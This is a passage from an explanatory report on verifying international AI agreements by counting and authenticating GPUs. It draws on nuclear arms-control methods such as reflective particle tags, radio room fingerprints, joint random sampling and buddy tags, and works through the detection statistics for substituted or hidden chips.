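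A log can also hold a chip's status, but the parties must decide who may change that status. If the exporting state can revoke a chip on its own, it has the power that the holder feared in a central registry. If both sides have to agree, the holder can block a revocation. The parties could instead let each side add signed statements, such as a report of a theft, and let each verifier decide which statements to accept.

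A blockchain is a log that many parties copy, with a rule for agreeing on the next entry. Public blockchains need elaborate rules because strangers can take part. Five states that know each other could require signatures from four of them, so that no single state could block an entry or force one through. The log could then continue if one state left or refused to cooperate, but its entries would be no more truthful.

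*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a more ambitious log, which Perry developed with Daniil Zhukov. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments that grows whenever the warhead moves or changes status. With each change, the owner supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the other side that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For instance, the owner can keep a warhead's location secret while proving that it has not gone to a forbidden place. The system combines an American hash function with a Russian one and stays secure as long as at least one of them is secure.

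None of these methods can show that the first entry was true. An operator can commit to a decoy as easily as to a GPU. Perry accepts that the system relies on accurate data, but argues that the United States and Russia keep their warhead databases accurate because an error could mean a lost weapon, and that foreign intelligence might expose a fake second database. The argument is weaker for chips, because a company that hides GPUs risks much less by keeping a second, false set of records.

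### Reflective tags for counting missiles

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a tag for counting missiles that nobody could gather in one place. The tag is a patch of clear resin full of shiny flakes of hematite, an iron mineral. Different flakes glint when light comes from different directions. To copy the tag, a forger would have to place thousands of flakes at the right angles.

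Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, explains that the design is based on Sandia's conclusion that a determined adversary can copy any flat pattern, and any surface feature visible at magnifications practical in the field. A random pattern with depth is the hardest to copy. If this is still true, it is a reason against identifying a chip by photographs of its surface when the holder is a state. Tolk also recommends removing some tags at random for laboratory analysis, because a forger can't know what the laboratory will look for.

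*Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication* (Gonzales, Wang and colleagues, 2009) made about 1.2 million comparisons between images of 244 tags. The software looked for distinctive points shared by two images. When the images showed the same tag under the same light, at least 3.28 per cent of the points matched, and usually about 45 per cent. The low scores came from blurred images. In all other pairs, at most 0.46 per cent matched, so any threshold between 0.46 and 3.28 per cent gave no errors. The software could not yet detect small changes to part of a tag.

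The prototype reader was less reliable than the tags. *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (Merkle, Horak and colleagues, 2010) reports 1,543 trials of the reader on three tags. It failed in 14 per cent of them, mostly because the software misread the printed label or didn't capture the image. It recognised the tag in all the other trials.

Merkle and colleagues also tested how well the tags stick to surfaces including circuit boards and chips. An epoxy version held so firmly to circuit boards that the tag material usually broke before the bond did. The original resin begins to soften at 50 °C, and many parts of a working GPU are hotter than that, so the flakes might shift. The usual reader also has to dock onto a frame around the tag, which would be awkward in a crowded server. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues describe a later version with a reader that doesn't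 touch the tag in *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*.

### Watching a sealed room by radio

*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that used a whole room as a marker. The room was a steel container six metres long, holding two antennas, 20 small rotating mirrors and empty steel drums that represented warheads. Radio waves from one antenna bounce off the mirrors, walls and drums before reaching the other. The challenge is the angle of every mirror, and the response is the signal strength at 100 frequencies.

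The inspector visits once to install the equipment and record the responses to a secret list of random challenges, and the parties seal the room. Afterwards the inspector sends challenges from home, perhaps one a minute, and the host has to answer quickly. Most of them can be random challenges that aren't on the list, because the host can't tell which ones are. Sending one challenge from the list every hour for a year would take 8,760 recorded responses, which the inspector could collect in about an hour at 0.4 seconds each.

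The readings remained stable over four weeks. Moving one drum by about a millimetre changed the response by more than the normal variation. Tobisch and colleagues also tried to predict the responses with machine learning. About a million recorded pairs were not enough with 16 or more mirrors, but the team estimates that 11 million pairs would break the system with 20 mirrors. A host could collect that many in about eight weeks of continuous measurement. If the trend in their results continues, about 30 mirrors would protect a room for a year.

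They name data centres as a possible use, but a working one is a poor fit because each repair would change the room's response and require another visit. The method would better suit a store of spare or switched-off GPUs. It can show only that nothing has moved since the first visit, so someone still has to check during that visit that the chips are real. Its advantage is that several states can each record their own secret list without sharing it, and they need not trust the equipment in the room afterwards.

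### An inspection between rivals

Suppose a host state declares 10,000 GPUs, split evenly between two data centres, and a rival state wants to check the declaration. The following procedure combines methods that researchers have so far proposed or tested separately.

At enrolment, each side reads every marker with its own equipment, and both sign the list. They also run a performance test on every chip and open a few at random in a laboratory, because a decoy that gets onto the list will pass every later check. If the inspectors bring tags to attach, the host may suspect that the tags contain hidden transmitters. Fetter and Garwin suggest that the inspectors supply twice as many tags as they need, so that the host's experts can take apart a randomly chosen half.

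Later, the inspectors announce a visit at short notice, and the host stops all movement in and out of both sites. The host must then commit to a tree before it knows which chips the inspectors will check. The tree has one leaf for each serial number, and each leaf gives the chip's site and position in the rack.

The two sides choose the sample together with a coin-flip protocol. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use one to generate random values in a device that monitors a data centre's network traffic, and it works equally well for choosing chips. Each side picks a long random number and gives the other its hash. When both have received the hashes, they reveal the numbers, a and b, and combine them with exclusive-or:

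r = a ⊕ b

If either side chose its number at random, the other can't predict or control r. A program that both sides have examined then turns r into a list of chips. The side that reveals its number last sees the result first and might refuse to continue, so a refusal has to count as a failed inspection.

Teams at both sites now read the chosen chips at the same time. Before each electronic reading, they disconnect the server from the network to prevent a relay. They also pick some rack positions at random, in case the racks contain chips that the host left off the list.

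Early commitment and simultaneous readings make double counting much easier to catch. Suppose the host moves 50 chips so that they are counted at both sites, and the inspectors visit on different days and compare their readings. They notice a moved chip only if they choose it both times. With 299 readings at each site, they have a 16 per cent chance of finding at least one, and they need about 1,200 at each site to reach 95 per cent. If the host must commit each chip to one place beforehand and the sites are read simultaneously, 50 chips are missing from where they should be, and about 600 readings in total are enough for a 95 per cent chance.

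In *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017) revived a method for inspecting hosts who refuse to let anyone tag or identify individual items, which Sandia first proposed in the early 1990s. The host gets one "buddy tag" for each permitted warhead and keeps it near the warhead, unattached. At a surprise inspection, the host must produce a tag for every warhead on the site. A motion sensor in each tag shows whether anyone moved it there after the inspection was announced. They built a prototype but did not work out how to guard the site's perimeter, which they expect to be harder for warheads than for missiles. It would be harder still for GPUs, which fit in a suitcase. Buddy tags also don't help an inspector tell a GPU from a decoy.

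Both sides have to trust the equipment that reads the markers. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* describes the same difficulty with warheads, where the host must be sure that the device leaks no secrets and the inspector must be able to rely on its result. For chips, the inspectors could bring several identical readers and let the host take apart all but one. An optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, could also send each side an identical copy of the reader's output. Cankaya and colleagues use splitters this way in their traffic monitor, so that the host can see that only hashes leave the building.

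### How many chips to read

If a share p of the fleet consists of substitutes, and the inspectors read n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one substitute is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one substitute chip, the number of readings, n, must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), where p is the fraction of chips that are substitutes. That means 299 readings if 1 per cent of the chips are substitutes, and 29 if 10 per cent are. The formula assumes that every substitute fails its reading.

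| Share substituted | Readings for a 95% chance | Readings for a 99% chance | Expected false rejections in the 95% sample, at a rate of 1% | At a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 30 | 3 |

The number of readings needed to detect a given share of substitutes hardly depends on the size of the fleet, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. A fleet of a million chips needs about as many readings as one of 50,000. But 1 per cent of a million is 10,000 chips, so inspectors of a large fleet need to detect a smaller share. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. Inspectors would need 598 readings to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing 5,000 substitutes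 in a million.

### What to do when a reading fails

False rejections can make these results meaningless. If 1 per cent of genuine chips fail a reading, 299 readings of an honest fleet have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. That is the same as the chance of finding a substitute when 1 per cent of the fleet is fake and the readings are perfect. Real equipment may fail more often. In Tee and Happel's test of timing fingerprints, 1.2 per cent of single readings identified the wrong chip. A reader that failed as often as Merkle and colleagues' prototype would produce about 42 failures in 299 readings.

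If the inspectors accept up to six failed readings in 299, they will wrongly accuse an honest host only about 3 per cent of the time, but their chance of noticing that 1 per cent of the fleet is fake will fall below 40 per cent. To bring that chance back to 95 per cent, they would need around 1,800 readings and a higher limit on failures.

Repeating failed readings is better. If failures are independent, a genuine chip with a 1 per cent failure rate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing twice in a row, and the chance of at least one such false alarm among 299 chips is about 3 per cent. A substitute still fails almost every time. But repetition doesn't help with a scratched tag or a chip whose timing has changed with age. The two sides could put such chips under joint seal and send them to a laboratory that both can observe.

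Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that rivals must agree in advance on how an investigation proceeds and how it ends. Detection won't deter cheating if a cheater can always blame a malfunction, but an agreement won't last long if every technical fault counts as a violation. Fetter and Garwin note that a host might deliberately cause false alarms to hide a later violation among them. A limit on unexplained failures would discourage this. For example, the host could be required to remove from service every chip whose failure it can't explain.

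Inspections can deter cheating without catching every attempt. Cankaya assumes that a state inside an agreement wants to keep any cheating secret, and is deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from exposure exceeds what it hopes to gain. Repeating small inspections can raise the chance of detection. If 1 per cent of the items are substitutes, one visit with 29 readings has only a 25 per cent chance of finding one, but ten such visits have a 95 per cent chance, provided the substitutes stay in place.

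### What the proposals for AI agreements rely on

Most of the recent proposals for verifying AI agreements give physical markers a supporting role. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspections as the method that states could use soonest. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The paper also discusses chips that prove their own location, but says that their keys would probably need better protection.

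*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that could each provide evidence independently. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices that tap the network or measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think the chips' own features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but a state would have to trust a supplier in a rival country, and insecure chips might need replacing. They list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that still need to be developed.

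Cankaya is more sceptical and thinks researchers should give low priority to making AI chips that rival states can both trust. He mentions a demonstration in which researchers hid a malicious change in a chip by altering only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. In his design, PUFs, seals and signing keys are useful extra layers of defence, but security depends on guards, cameras and random inspections. Cankaya and colleagues likewise avoid any processor that both sides must trust. Their device hashes all traffic in and out of a data centre, so a verifier can later ask the operator to account for a random sample. The verifier can then check whether the declared work explains the traffic, but cannot tell which chips did the work.

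*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Ansari argues that hardware should reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One of its schemes needs special verification hardware in every data centre, together with a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

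The two views of on-chip security are easier to reconcile for counting chips than for monitoring what the chips compute. Inspectors can quickly check all 10,000 GPUs using each chip's own key, and can test whether to believe the result by physically examining 299 of them. If some chips pass the key check but fail the physical examination, the inspectors know that someone has extracted keys.

### Chips that nobody declared

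Every method so far starts from a list that doesn't include hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues treat the search for them as a separate task, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it out of their design.

Fetter and Garwin faced the same problem with hidden weapons, which tags couldn't reveal. But tags stopped a state from mixing hidden weapons with its legal ones, so it would need separate depots, workshops and transport for them, and one accidental sighting could expose the secret stockpile. This deterrent is weaker for chips, because a hidden cluster can work for years in one building and send its results out over a cable.

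A large cluster uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, which satellites can detect with infrared cameras. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-positive rate. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and small sites are harder to spot.

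*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking the chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could enrol each one as it leaves the production line and later ask where it is:

hidden chips = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed

This check is only as accurate as the first number. For chips sold before enrolment began, the parties have to rely on old sales records. If a state had bought a million GPUs and the records were uncertain by 2 per cent, it could keep 20,000 of them off the list without anyone being able to prove a discrepancy. Inspectors would then depend on the layers of verification that need no marker, such as an employee reporting the site.
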